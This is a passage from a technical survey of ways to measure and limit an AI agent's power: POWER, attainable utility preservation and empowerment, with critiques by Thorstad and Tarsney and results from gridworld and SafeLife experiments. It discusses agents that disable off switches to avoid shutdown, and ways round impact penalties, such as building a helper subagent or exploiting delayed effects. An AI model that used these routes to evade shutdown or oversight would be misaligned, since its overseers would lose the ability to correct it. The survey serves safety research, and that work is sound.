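The conclusion from Proposition 6.6 also reverses, because the Office now contains a copy of the Server room and so has at least as much POWER as the Server room for most distributions. Using the orbit does not prevent this, because the orbit includes every permutation of the states. Even if we start from a sensible distribution in which colour never matters, most of its permutations give the same reward to unrelated states, such as S1 and a blue-lit O2.

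Choosing a goal distribution that ignores colour fixes this. If all eight versions of O1 share one reward and all eight versions of O2 share another, POWER returns to exactly 2/3. If colour makes up 1 per cent of the reward and the underlying outcome 99 per cent, POWER is about 0.669. But this choice relies on a judgement that colour hardly matters, which can't be derived from the dynamics model. That judgement might be wrong if someone outside could see the lamp through a window, because eight colours are enough to send three bits of information per signal.

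Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses a similar construction against the claim that most agents avoid shutdown. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. In the fork example, five dream states are enough, since they give the agent a POWER of 5/6 under uniform rewards. He presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the dream states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would not, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland.

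Merging states can also mislead a verifier. A model that merged S1 to S4 into a single state would give the Server room a POWER of 1/2, the same as Off, and a certificate based on that model would not account for any differences among the four outcomes.

### When an extra thousand options hardly register

The lamp example shows that POWER can rise without any important change. POWER can also barely change when an agent's options double, as it did between the rooms with 100 and 200 outcomes. Under uniform rewards, going from $n$ to $2n$ options adds about $1/(2n)$, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 outcomes raises POWER only from 0.9990 to 0.9995.

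One could convert a room's POWER, $P$, back into an equivalent number of options, $P/(1-P)$. That restores the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 options, but it also magnifies errors. If a verifier's upper bound on $P$ for the smaller room is too high by 0.0005, the conversion gives about 2,000 options instead of 1,000.

This saturation comes from the goal distribution. With uniform rewards, a large set of options almost always contains something close to the best possible, so further options add little. If each goal instead rewards exactly one outcome out of a million, all equally likely, then 1,000 options give a POWER of 0.001 and 2,000 give 0.002. Under the coin-flip distribution, ten options already give 0.999. An upper limit of 0.9 on POWER would therefore allow up to nine options with uniform rewards, three with coin flips and 900,000 with single-outcome goals.

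### Flexibility and freedom of choice in economics

Economists faced a similar problem when they asked how to value a menu of options before anyone chooses from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who ranks menus now and picks from one later. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to an enlarged version of that menu brings none either. Every complete and transitive ranking of finite menus that meets these conditions has the form

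$$v(A) = \sum_k \max_{x \in A} u_k(x),$$

as if the person were unsure which of several future tastes $u_k$ they would have. For a room that leads directly to permanent outcomes, POWER has the same form, with goals in place of tastes.

The theorem supports the formula but does not determine the goal distribution. Doubling all the utilities of a taste and halving its probability leaves the ranking of menus unchanged, so a person's choices among menus can't reveal how likely each taste is. The framework does allow redundant options to add no value. If someone sees no benefit in adding a blue-lit O1 to a menu that already has a red-lit one, Kreps's second condition implies that the blue version adds nothing to any larger menu that includes the red one.

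In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) wanted to rank menus by freedom of choice without depending on tastes. They proposed three axioms: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, a menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with one, and adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare. The only ranking that satisfies all three orders menus by their number of options.

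The independence axiom causes the trouble in the lamp example. By the first axiom, a menu with only a blue-lit O1 offers as much freedom as a menu with only S1. Independence requires the two menus to stay equal when a red-lit O1 is added to both. One outcome in two colours would then offer as much freedom as two quite different outcomes. Pattanaik and Xu raised this kind of difficulty themselves, with a train and two cars that differ only in colour. POWER with independent, identically distributed rewards also ranks such rooms by counting, so it has the same fault.

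### From theorems to catastrophe

Thorstad's wider criticism concerns the use of power-seeking theorems to argue that AI may disempower humanity. That argument needs three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

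Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The second claim therefore doesn't follow from the first for an agent with several goals. The third doesn't follow from the second either, since most people want a salary and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. He thinks the theorems of Turner and colleagues support claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are much weaker than the third claim. Turner and colleagues also suggested that optimal agents with $\gamma$ close to 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense, but they called this a conjecture.

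Thorstad also questions what the count of permutations is supposed to describe. An agent acts on the reward function it has, or on its uncertainty about that function, so permuting its rewards on paper doesn't change what it does. The count must therefore describe other agents that designers might have built, but designers do not pick reward functions at random. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her, and most permutations of the true moral values would favour something other than helping. That is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad argues that this difficulty needs its own argument. He seems right about this, because the theorems contain no information about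 designers.

Thorstad also objects that the models are too simple, because they use basic reinforcement learning to represent the thinking of an agent skilled enough to overcome humanity. The work on retargetable procedures partly answers this objection, since it covers many procedures that are not optimal. As Thorstad points out, its extension to highly capable trained agents remains conjectural.

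Most of these objections concern predictions of behaviour, so they don't invalidate a proven upper bound on POWER. Dreamland, however, affects the measure itself.

### Power without knowledge of goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of instrumental convergence and identifies its limits. Instead of discounted rewards, he uses finite decision trees in which only the final outcome matters. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance about goals, he draws the agent's utility function from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions some probability, and almost never produces a utility function that rates all outcomes equally.

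"Wider range" can be defined precisely in several ways, which have different consequences for an expected-utility maximiser choosing between two situations.

| The more powerful situation offers a set of lotteries that | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| contains the other set and more | More likely to choose it, but not certain |
| contains the other set in its interior | Certain to choose it |
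| contains a relabelled copy of the other set and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| contains a relabelled copy of the other set in its interior | More likely to choose it, but not certain |

Gallow objected that results like these are nearly true by definition, because an ability that requires no sacrifice can never be a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that they also imply that agents will make sacrifices for power. Every agent in his model will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a situation that is more powerful in the interior sense. The results also cover survival, provided the agent could do nothing and so produce the same lottery as if it had been destroyed.

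This generality leaves many situations unranked. The Server room and the Office give access to different outcomes, so neither set contains the other. A relabelled copy of the Office's lotteries fits inside the Server room's set, but it lies on the edge. The general result therefore guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the Server room.

Tarsney then proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict in this way what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over seven possible outcomes. The first lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/6. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/3, leaving each of the others with 1/9. The table shows his two extreme cases and adds one with uniform rewards.

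| How the agent values the seven outcomes | Eliminate one | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Six are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| One is worth 1 and six are worth 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Independent uniform values | 0.56 | 0.58 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the one good outcome. None of the three distributions favours a particular outcome, yet they give different rankings of the situations, so neutrality between outcomes is not enough to determine a ranking by power. Tarsney considers a measure that does rank everything: the highest probability that the agent could give to an event, averaged over all events. For rooms like those in the fork example, this is the same as POWER with coin-flip rewards, so it is one more choice of goal distribution.

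He makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Under every utility function, no other situation has a higher expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI agents instead live among many strong rivals, as even the most powerful people do now, he expects instrumental convergence to be much less useful for predicting their behaviour.

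### What a verifier could require

The simplest option is to write one goal distribution into the specification. POWER then has a definite value, and people can openly dispute the distribution, including whether lamp colours matter. But a bound on an average only loosely limits the value for any single goal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's actual goal has probability $p$ in the distribution, proving that POWER is at most $c$ guarantees only that the normalised value for that goal is at most $c/p$. To guarantee that the agent achieves no more than half of the possible value on any of seven equally likely goals, the bound on POWER would have to be 1/14 or lower, but even Off has a POWER of 1/7.

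A verifier could instead require the bound for a whole class of distributions. POWER under a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of the separate POWER values, so a bound that holds for each of ten distributions also holds for every mixture of them. The class can't include every distribution, because a goal that gives every state a reward of 1 has a POWER of 1 everywhere, including Off, so no threshold below 1 could hold for all goals.

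A narrower class might contain only goals that reward a catastrophe. If O1 is a catastrophe, the goal that rewards it gives the Office a POWER of 1 and the Server room a POWER of 0, a difference that does not show in the uniform average. With this class, the specification again depends on a list that people have to write. Because the list contains outcomes rather than acts, it covers unforeseen routes to a listed catastrophe, but not unlisted catastrophes.

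The remaining possibility is to compare options by inclusion and do without a goal distribution. Let $G(s)$ contain the visit distributions available from $s$, with the present visit removed and the rest scaled to add up to 1. If every member of $G(s)$ also belongs to $G(s')$, or is a mixture of its members, then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \le \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma) \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{D}.$$

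Conversely, if some member of $G(s)$ lies outside all those mixtures, then $s$ is strictly better for some reward function, by the separation theorem that Tarsney uses in his proofs. Inclusion is therefore exactly the part of the ranking on which all goal distributions agree. A developer could choose a situation that people already accept as the reference and use the verifier to prove that the agent's options never go beyond those available there.

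Such a requirement would register an increase from 1,000 to 2,000 options if the larger set contained the smaller, and it would not rank the Office with its lamp above the Server room. But it leaves most pairs unranked. Even Off does not count as less powerful than the Office, because an agent in the Office can't reach Off. The requirement also does not account for the size of a difference. One lamp colour missing from the reference situation would violate it just as a thousand new servers would, unless someone had first declared the colours equivalent.

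## Attainable utility preservation: limiting change in what the agent could achieve

Like the inclusion test, attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares an agent's options with those in a reference situation, but it gives a number for every comparison. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed it as a way to avoid side effects. Their example is a factory robot whose designers give it a faulty goal and later correct it. If the robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. They therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's task reward when it changes its ability to pursue other goals, hoping it will also stay able to pursue the corrected one.

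### The penalty

The attainable utility of a goal $R$ after action $a$ is the value the agent would get if it took $a$ now and then pursued $R$ perfectly:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_R(s').$$

The designer chooses a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and a baseline action $\varnothing$, usually "do nothing". The penalty adds up how far the action moves each attainable utility away from its baseline value:

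$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The agent then maximises its task reward minus a scaled and weighted penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The penalty needs a scale because the units of reward are arbitrary: doubling every auxiliary reward doubles the unscaled penalty without changing what the agent could do. If all auxiliary rewards are positive, one can divide the penalty by the total attainable utility under the baseline, $\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the scaled penalty counts against the task reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and the episode then ends, all attainable utilities fall to zero. The unscaled penalty then equals the scale, so the agent's net reward is $1-\lambda$. This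 is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the agent never finishes the task.

The penalty covers gains in attainable utility as well as losses, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot predicts that its engineers will switch it off unless it acts. If it hides in the factory, its attainable utility for almost every goal will be higher than if it had been switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

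POWER averages over a whole goal distribution, whereas AUP needs only one value function for each auxiliary reward, which an agent can learn by trial and error. The set of auxiliary rewards need not include the correct goal, because Turner and colleagues rely on attainable utilities rising and falling together. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. A finite set also makes verification easier, since a verifier can solve one planning problem per reward. But because the penalty is made up of differences between attainable utilities, the verifier needs both lower and upper bounds on them.

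### Seven auxiliary rewards at the fork

For the fork example, we use one auxiliary reward for each of the seven permanent outcomes. Each pays 1 per step in its own outcome and nothing elsewhere. We multiply values by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma$ approach 1. An attainable utility is then close to 1 if the agent can still reach the outcome and 0 if it can't. The penalty is the number of outcomes that an action makes reachable or unreachable, compared with the baseline.

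| First move | Outcomes still reachable | Penalty if the baseline is waiting | Penalty if the baseline is being switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 7 | 0 | Not available |
| Server room | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Office | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Off | 1 | 6 | 0 |

If the agent can wait, every other move makes some outcomes unreachable, and being switched off has the largest penalty because it makes six unreachable. If the agent cannot wait and will be switched off by default, entering the Server room makes four outcomes reachable and one unreachable, for a penalty of 5. Entering the Office makes two reachable and one unreachable, for a penalty of 3.

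The two columns rank the moves in opposite orders, although the rooms and the agent are the same. When the baseline is waiting, a penalty limit of 4 would allow the Server room and forbid Off, and when the baseline is Off, it would do the reverse. The penalty therefore measures change from a baseline, not power. Both columns fit the penalty's original purpose, since designers want an agent that accepts a shutdown already under way but doesn't switch itself off unprompted.

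The baseline also affects the weight of the penalty. The total attainable utility is 7 under waiting and 1 under Off. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the value in the gridworld experiments, the penalty for entering the Server room is $0.67 \times 3/7$, or about 0.29, under the waiting baseline and $0.67 \times 5$, or 3.35, under the Off baseline.

AUP also differs from POWER because it takes absolute values before adding. If the baseline is entering the Office, an agent that enters the Server room instead loses two outcomes and gains four, so the penalty is 6, the same as for moving from waiting to Off. The average attainable utility over the seven goals rises only from 2/7 to 4/7, because the gains partly cancel the losses. A small penalty guarantees a small change in that average, since the absolute change in an average can't exceed the average absolute change. But a large penalty may reflect an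 exchange of some options for others.

Choosing the auxiliary set also requires the same judgement as choosing a goal distribution. With the eight lamp colours included and one auxiliary reward for each of the resulting 21 outcomes, the penalties relative to waiting become 5 for the Office and 17 for the Server room. Turner suggested on the podcast AXRP that auxiliary goals should use the same kinds of variables as the agent's main goal, such as objects rather than the positions of individual molecules.

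### What counts as doing nothing

When an environment can change without the agent acting, "what would have happened otherwise" can mean at least three things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses small environments designed to show how two common baselines, the starting state and a world in which the agent never acted, can give an agent bad incentives.

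The simplest baseline is the starting state. In the sushi restaurant example, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to prevent the change.

A second option, the inaction baseline, compares the current world with what it would be now if the agent had never acted. This gives the agent no reason to interfere with the customer, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized at every step for which the vase stays intact. To avoid further penalties, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

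AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But earlier actions become part of the baseline. In an example from the AXRP interview, an agent opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Doing nothing would now let the vase break, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner said he knew of no clean way to keep the benefits of this baseline without such cases. He also pointed out that some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

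The penalty can also be too small when an action's effects are delayed. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. At $\gamma = 0.996$, its attainable utility is 250 if it disables the switch now and 249 if it does nothing now, because it could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1. To fix this, Turner and colleagues use a model to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare attainable utilities at the end. By then the agent is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it did nothing, so the penalty is large. A verifier that used this version would have to know what happens when the agent does nothing for several steps.

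### The gridworld experiments

In the 2019 study, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each with a different side effect to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling an off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back on its conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It scored 1 for completing its task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never observed this loss.

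The researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, with a reward between 0 and 1 for every state, and trained each agent for 6,000 episodes. The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The researchers changed one design choice at a time to see which mattered.

| Agent | Crate | Human | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
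| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

To pass the off-switch test, an agent had to let the shutdown happen and leave the task unfinished. The model-free version failed because of the delay described above, and the version that counted only losses failed because staying on is not a loss.

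Five random rewards were enough to protect the right thing, even though none of them described crates or people. This supports the idea that attainable utilities for different goals change together, at least in grids with a few dozen states and a single important side effect each.

Relative reachability, the last row of the table, is the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced. It asks how many states an action puts out of reach. Let $\rho(x;y)$ be the best achievable expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$. With current state $s$ and baseline state $s'$, the measure is

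$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\!\left(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\, 0\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. It replaced a cruder test that asked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state and so treated one broken vase like a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues place relative reachability and AUP in one family, weighted sums of differences in value, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, does the same. They differ in that relative reachability uses one goal per state and counts only losses. At the fork with $\gamma = 1$ and waiting as the baseline, it gives 0.5 for the Server room, 0.7 for the Office and 0.9 for Off, the same order as AUP. With Off as the baseline, it gives 0.1 for both rooms, since each loses access to Off and the gains don't count. It therefore could not tell a verifier that the Server room offers more.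 Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains, so the table supports those two choices more than it supports random rewards over reachability.

### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

The gridworld agents learned a separate value for every state, which is impossible in large environments. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward by building or removing certain patterns, while green patterns represent things it should leave alone. The game has billions of states, and one disturbance can spread chaotically. Wainwright and Eckersley noted that neither AUP nor relative reachability could yet handle large, changing worlds.

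In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. They trained a neural network to compress each screen it had seen into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate the attainable utility of this reward. Finally, they trained the agent on its task with the penalty, gradually raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. The side-effect score measured how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

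| Task | Side effects, compared with training without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28 per cent | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63 per cent | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39 per cent | 11 per cent higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75 per cent | About the same |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects than AUP when the task was to remove red cells or to build among more green cells. Both methods did well on the easy building task. The simpler penalty led to less reward than AUP in all three tasks. When cells appeared at random, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually got no reward. AUP restricted the agent less because it penalizes reversible changes only slightly, such as moving a crate that the agent can move back.

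The results on side effects are encouraging but uneven. The researchers tested agents on their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of these environments. In separate runs on the easy building task, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 per cent. At a weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

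In the gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards had meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one worked well, but Turner and colleagues were surprised by how poorly four and eight performed. They suspected that one could be enough because breaking patterns lowers optimal value for most goals at once, but they could not explain why adding more made the results worse. The penalty also used a network's estimate of attainable utility instead of the true value, so the experiment shows that a learned signal discouraged certain disturbances, but it provides no bound on what the agents could have achieved.

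### Helpers that act for the agent

Turner and colleagues listed as an open problem effects too distant to change the agent's own attainable utilities. Armstrong turned this gap into an objection in a series of essays, *Subagents and impact measures*. Because the penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve, an agent could keep its own attainable utilities level while building a helper, a second agent that pursues the same task. In an *Appendix* to the series, Armstrong argues that the helper can then become very powerful and reshape the world without triggering the penalty.

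Suppose the agent at the fork has one more action, which launches a helper that enters the Server room. The agent stays where it is and can still reach all seven outcomes, so every attainable utility is the same as after waiting and the penalty is 0, even though the helper now controls the Server room. If the helper's activity began to affect the agent's options, the agent could design the helper to compensate, for example by blocking a door whenever the agent would otherwise gain from the helper's work.

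Such a helper may be hard to build. An agent able to build one powerful helper could presumably build others for the auxiliary goals, so its attainable utilities already reflect that option. Spending its resources on a helper with a different purpose would lower those utilities and incur a penalty. The helper would also be restricted afterwards, because it would have to keep them level. But neither point rules out every design, and a capable agent needs only one that works. The restriction on the helper is also weak when the auxiliary set is small; in SafeLife, it would have had to keep only one attainable utility steady.

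Another reply is to change which goal the penalty uses. In the AXRP interview, Turner suggested penalising the agent for large increases in its ability to pursue its own main goal. A helper is useful to the agent only if it contributes to that goal, so it seems that any useful helper would affect the penalty. The penalty can also only subtract from the task reward, so the agent's penalised reward can never exceed its attainable utility for the task.

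But this penalty would miss the helper for the same reason that a limit on gains per action misses the master key. An agent that does nothing can still build the helper at the next step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$, building it now raises the normalised attainable utility by at most 0.01. Simulating several steps of inaction doesn't solve this, because the agent can still build the helper afterwards, whereas its chance to disable the switch expires. Comparing against what a less capable agent could do would avoid the problem, but someone has to specify how much less capable that agent should be.

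Turner became doubtful that AUP could restrain very capable systems. In the interview, he said he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop power-seeking within the framework of utility maximisation. He also expected competition to push developers to allow more and more impact. In his dissertation, he wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

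The helper also shows that the penalty protects the agent's abilities rather than its owner's. When a robot breaks a vase, the loss falls mainly on the vase's owner. Turner's answer in the interview was that a robot's possible actions are much easier to list than a person's, and that a robot that stays capable and correctable can still serve its owner. *Conservative Agency* relies on this connection between correctability and serving the owner, but it fails with a helper because correcting the original agent need not stop the helper. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also notes that AUP protects the agent's own future options.

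### AUP as one objective among several

Recent proposals borrow parts of AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but replaces attainable utilities, the part of AUP that concerns the agent's abilities, with scores from several overseers. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

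Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an AUP-style term a fixed place in a ranking of five objectives. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent should, in order of priority:

1. wait for human approval,
2. keep the off switch working,
3. tell the truth,
4. have little impact,
5. do its task.

The setting is a game in which neither the assistant nor the human observes the full state of the world. The assistant can act, wait for approval or shut itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

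Because the assistant doesn't know the true state, the impact term uses its beliefs. Let $b$ be its probability distribution over states before a move and $b'$ the one after it. The designer chooses $k$ auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1. If $m_i$ is the expected value of the $i$-th utility under $b$ and $m_i'$ its expected value under $b'$, the impact is

$$\frac{|m_1' - m_1| + \dots + |m_k' - m_k|}{k}.$$

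Because the formula has no maximum over policies, it compares only the states themselves, not what the agent could reach from them. A designer could account for reachable options by choosing utilities that describe them, such as one that equals 1 whenever the off switch works. With one utility for each of the fork's seven outcomes, entering the Server room has an impact of 0, since neither the fork nor the Server room is a permanent outcome, while going to Off has an impact of 1/7. A limit on this term would therefore not limit power in the sense of reachable outcomes.

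The ranking replaces AUP's single weight $\lambda$ with five weights, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, that have large gaps between them. If task reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, one condition is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c_{\min}$ is a negative number no lower than −1. An impact of size $|c_{\min}|$ then costs more than the largest possible gain on the task. With $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.01$, caution must weigh more than 200 times as much as the task. Nayebi proves that under such conditions, in a single round, an optimal assistant waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has no measured impact. If the objectives are learned with some error, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error.

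The extension to many rounds applies only to agents that discount future rewards steeply. It assumes that three safety margins each exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. The margin for the impact term is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$ because the weights decrease, so the assumption can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. A reward two steps ahead then counts for less than 1.3 per cent of an immediate one, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that plans over long tasks.

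Nayebi handles helpers with a rule outside the impact term. The model has an explicit action for launching another agent, and every agent launched this way inherits the same five objectives. This would stop the helper at the fork from pursuing the task without restraint, if the system recognises the launch. The rule would cover a helper assembled through ordinary actions, such as writing a program that someone else later runs, only if the model classified those actions as a launch.

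## Empowerment: the information capacity of an agent's actions

Empowerment measures, in bits, how many different results an agent can reliably bring about. It uses no reward functions, whereas POWER and AUP both depend on reward functions that someone has to choose.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. To single out one of $n$ equally likely possibilities takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so four possibilities take 2 bits and eight take 3. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the average uncertainty is lower. Entropy measures it:

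$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a result $S$,

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A),$$

where $H(S \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the result that remains for someone who knows the action. Take a two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position 10 per cent of the time. If an agent chooses each position half the time, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows the choice still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

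This number depends on the agent's habits as well as on the switch. If the agent always chooses "on", its choice tells an observer nothing new, and the mutual information is 0 although the switch works as well as before. Channel capacity removes the dependence on habit. A channel is a set of probabilities $p(s \mid a)$ that link what someone sends to what arrives, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can produce:

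$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The switch's capacity is 0.53 bits, reached when the agent chooses each position half the time. This is a little over half the capacity of a perfect switch, even though the agent gets the position it wants nine times out of ten. A switch that fails half the time has a capacity of 0, but one that always fails has a capacity of 1 bit because the agent can reverse every choice.

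### From channels to agents

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent's actions as the signal sent and its later sensor reading as the signal received. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the state or observation that follows:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

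Empowerment was meant to be a drive that could serve any animal or robot. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each gives its holder more choice about what to do next.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has only one result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is 0. The capacity is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a review also titled *Empowerment*. This makes the capacity easy to calculate for the fork example.

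| State | One-step empowerment | Empowerment for two or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Office | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Server room | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Fork | 2 bits | $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits |

One step ahead, the fork and the Server room have equal empowerment because each leads to four states. Two steps ahead, an agent at the fork could be in any of the ten states.

The logarithm makes thresholds easier to set for empowerment than for POWER. Each doubling of the number of distinguishable outcomes adds 1 bit, so going from 1,000 outcomes to 2,000 raises empowerment from about 10 bits to about 11, but barely changes POWER with uniform rewards. In a deterministic world, a limit of 3 bits allows at most eight distinguishable outcomes.

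Like POWER, empowerment describes what an agent could do rather than what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between agent and environment, and a particular controller may not reach it. A proven upper bound on either measure therefore holds whichever neural network controls the agent, as long as the measure's definition covers everything that network can do.

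For the same reason, nobody can calculate empowerment from a record of past behaviour. If an agent has always entered the Server room, its log contains no variation. Logs can also suggest influence that an agent doesn't have. If a robot turns on its headlight at dusk, the headlight predicts darkness in the log, although it doesn't cause it. Salge and colleagues therefore require the probabilities that hold when someone sets the action from outside, which rules out common causes of this kind.

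### How far ahead to look

In the earlier corridor example, an agent had to walk ten steps to reach the Server room. At the start of that corridor, empowerment is 0 bits for every horizon up to ten steps and 2 bits for horizons of eleven steps or more. The same delay affected POWER gradually, through the discount rate. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future.

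Over a very long horizon, empowerment can stop distinguishing between states. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined places, where the agent can reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where it can reach about 46. Over 100 steps the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square has the same empowerment, $\log_2 100$ or 6.6 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors had found that squares with high five-step empowerment also tend to be close to the rest of the maze, which suggests that a short horizon can be used in place of a long one. But this depends on the environment being similar throughout. In a grid with one movable box, the relationship did not hold wherever the box lay beyond the horizon.

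### Turner's counterexamples

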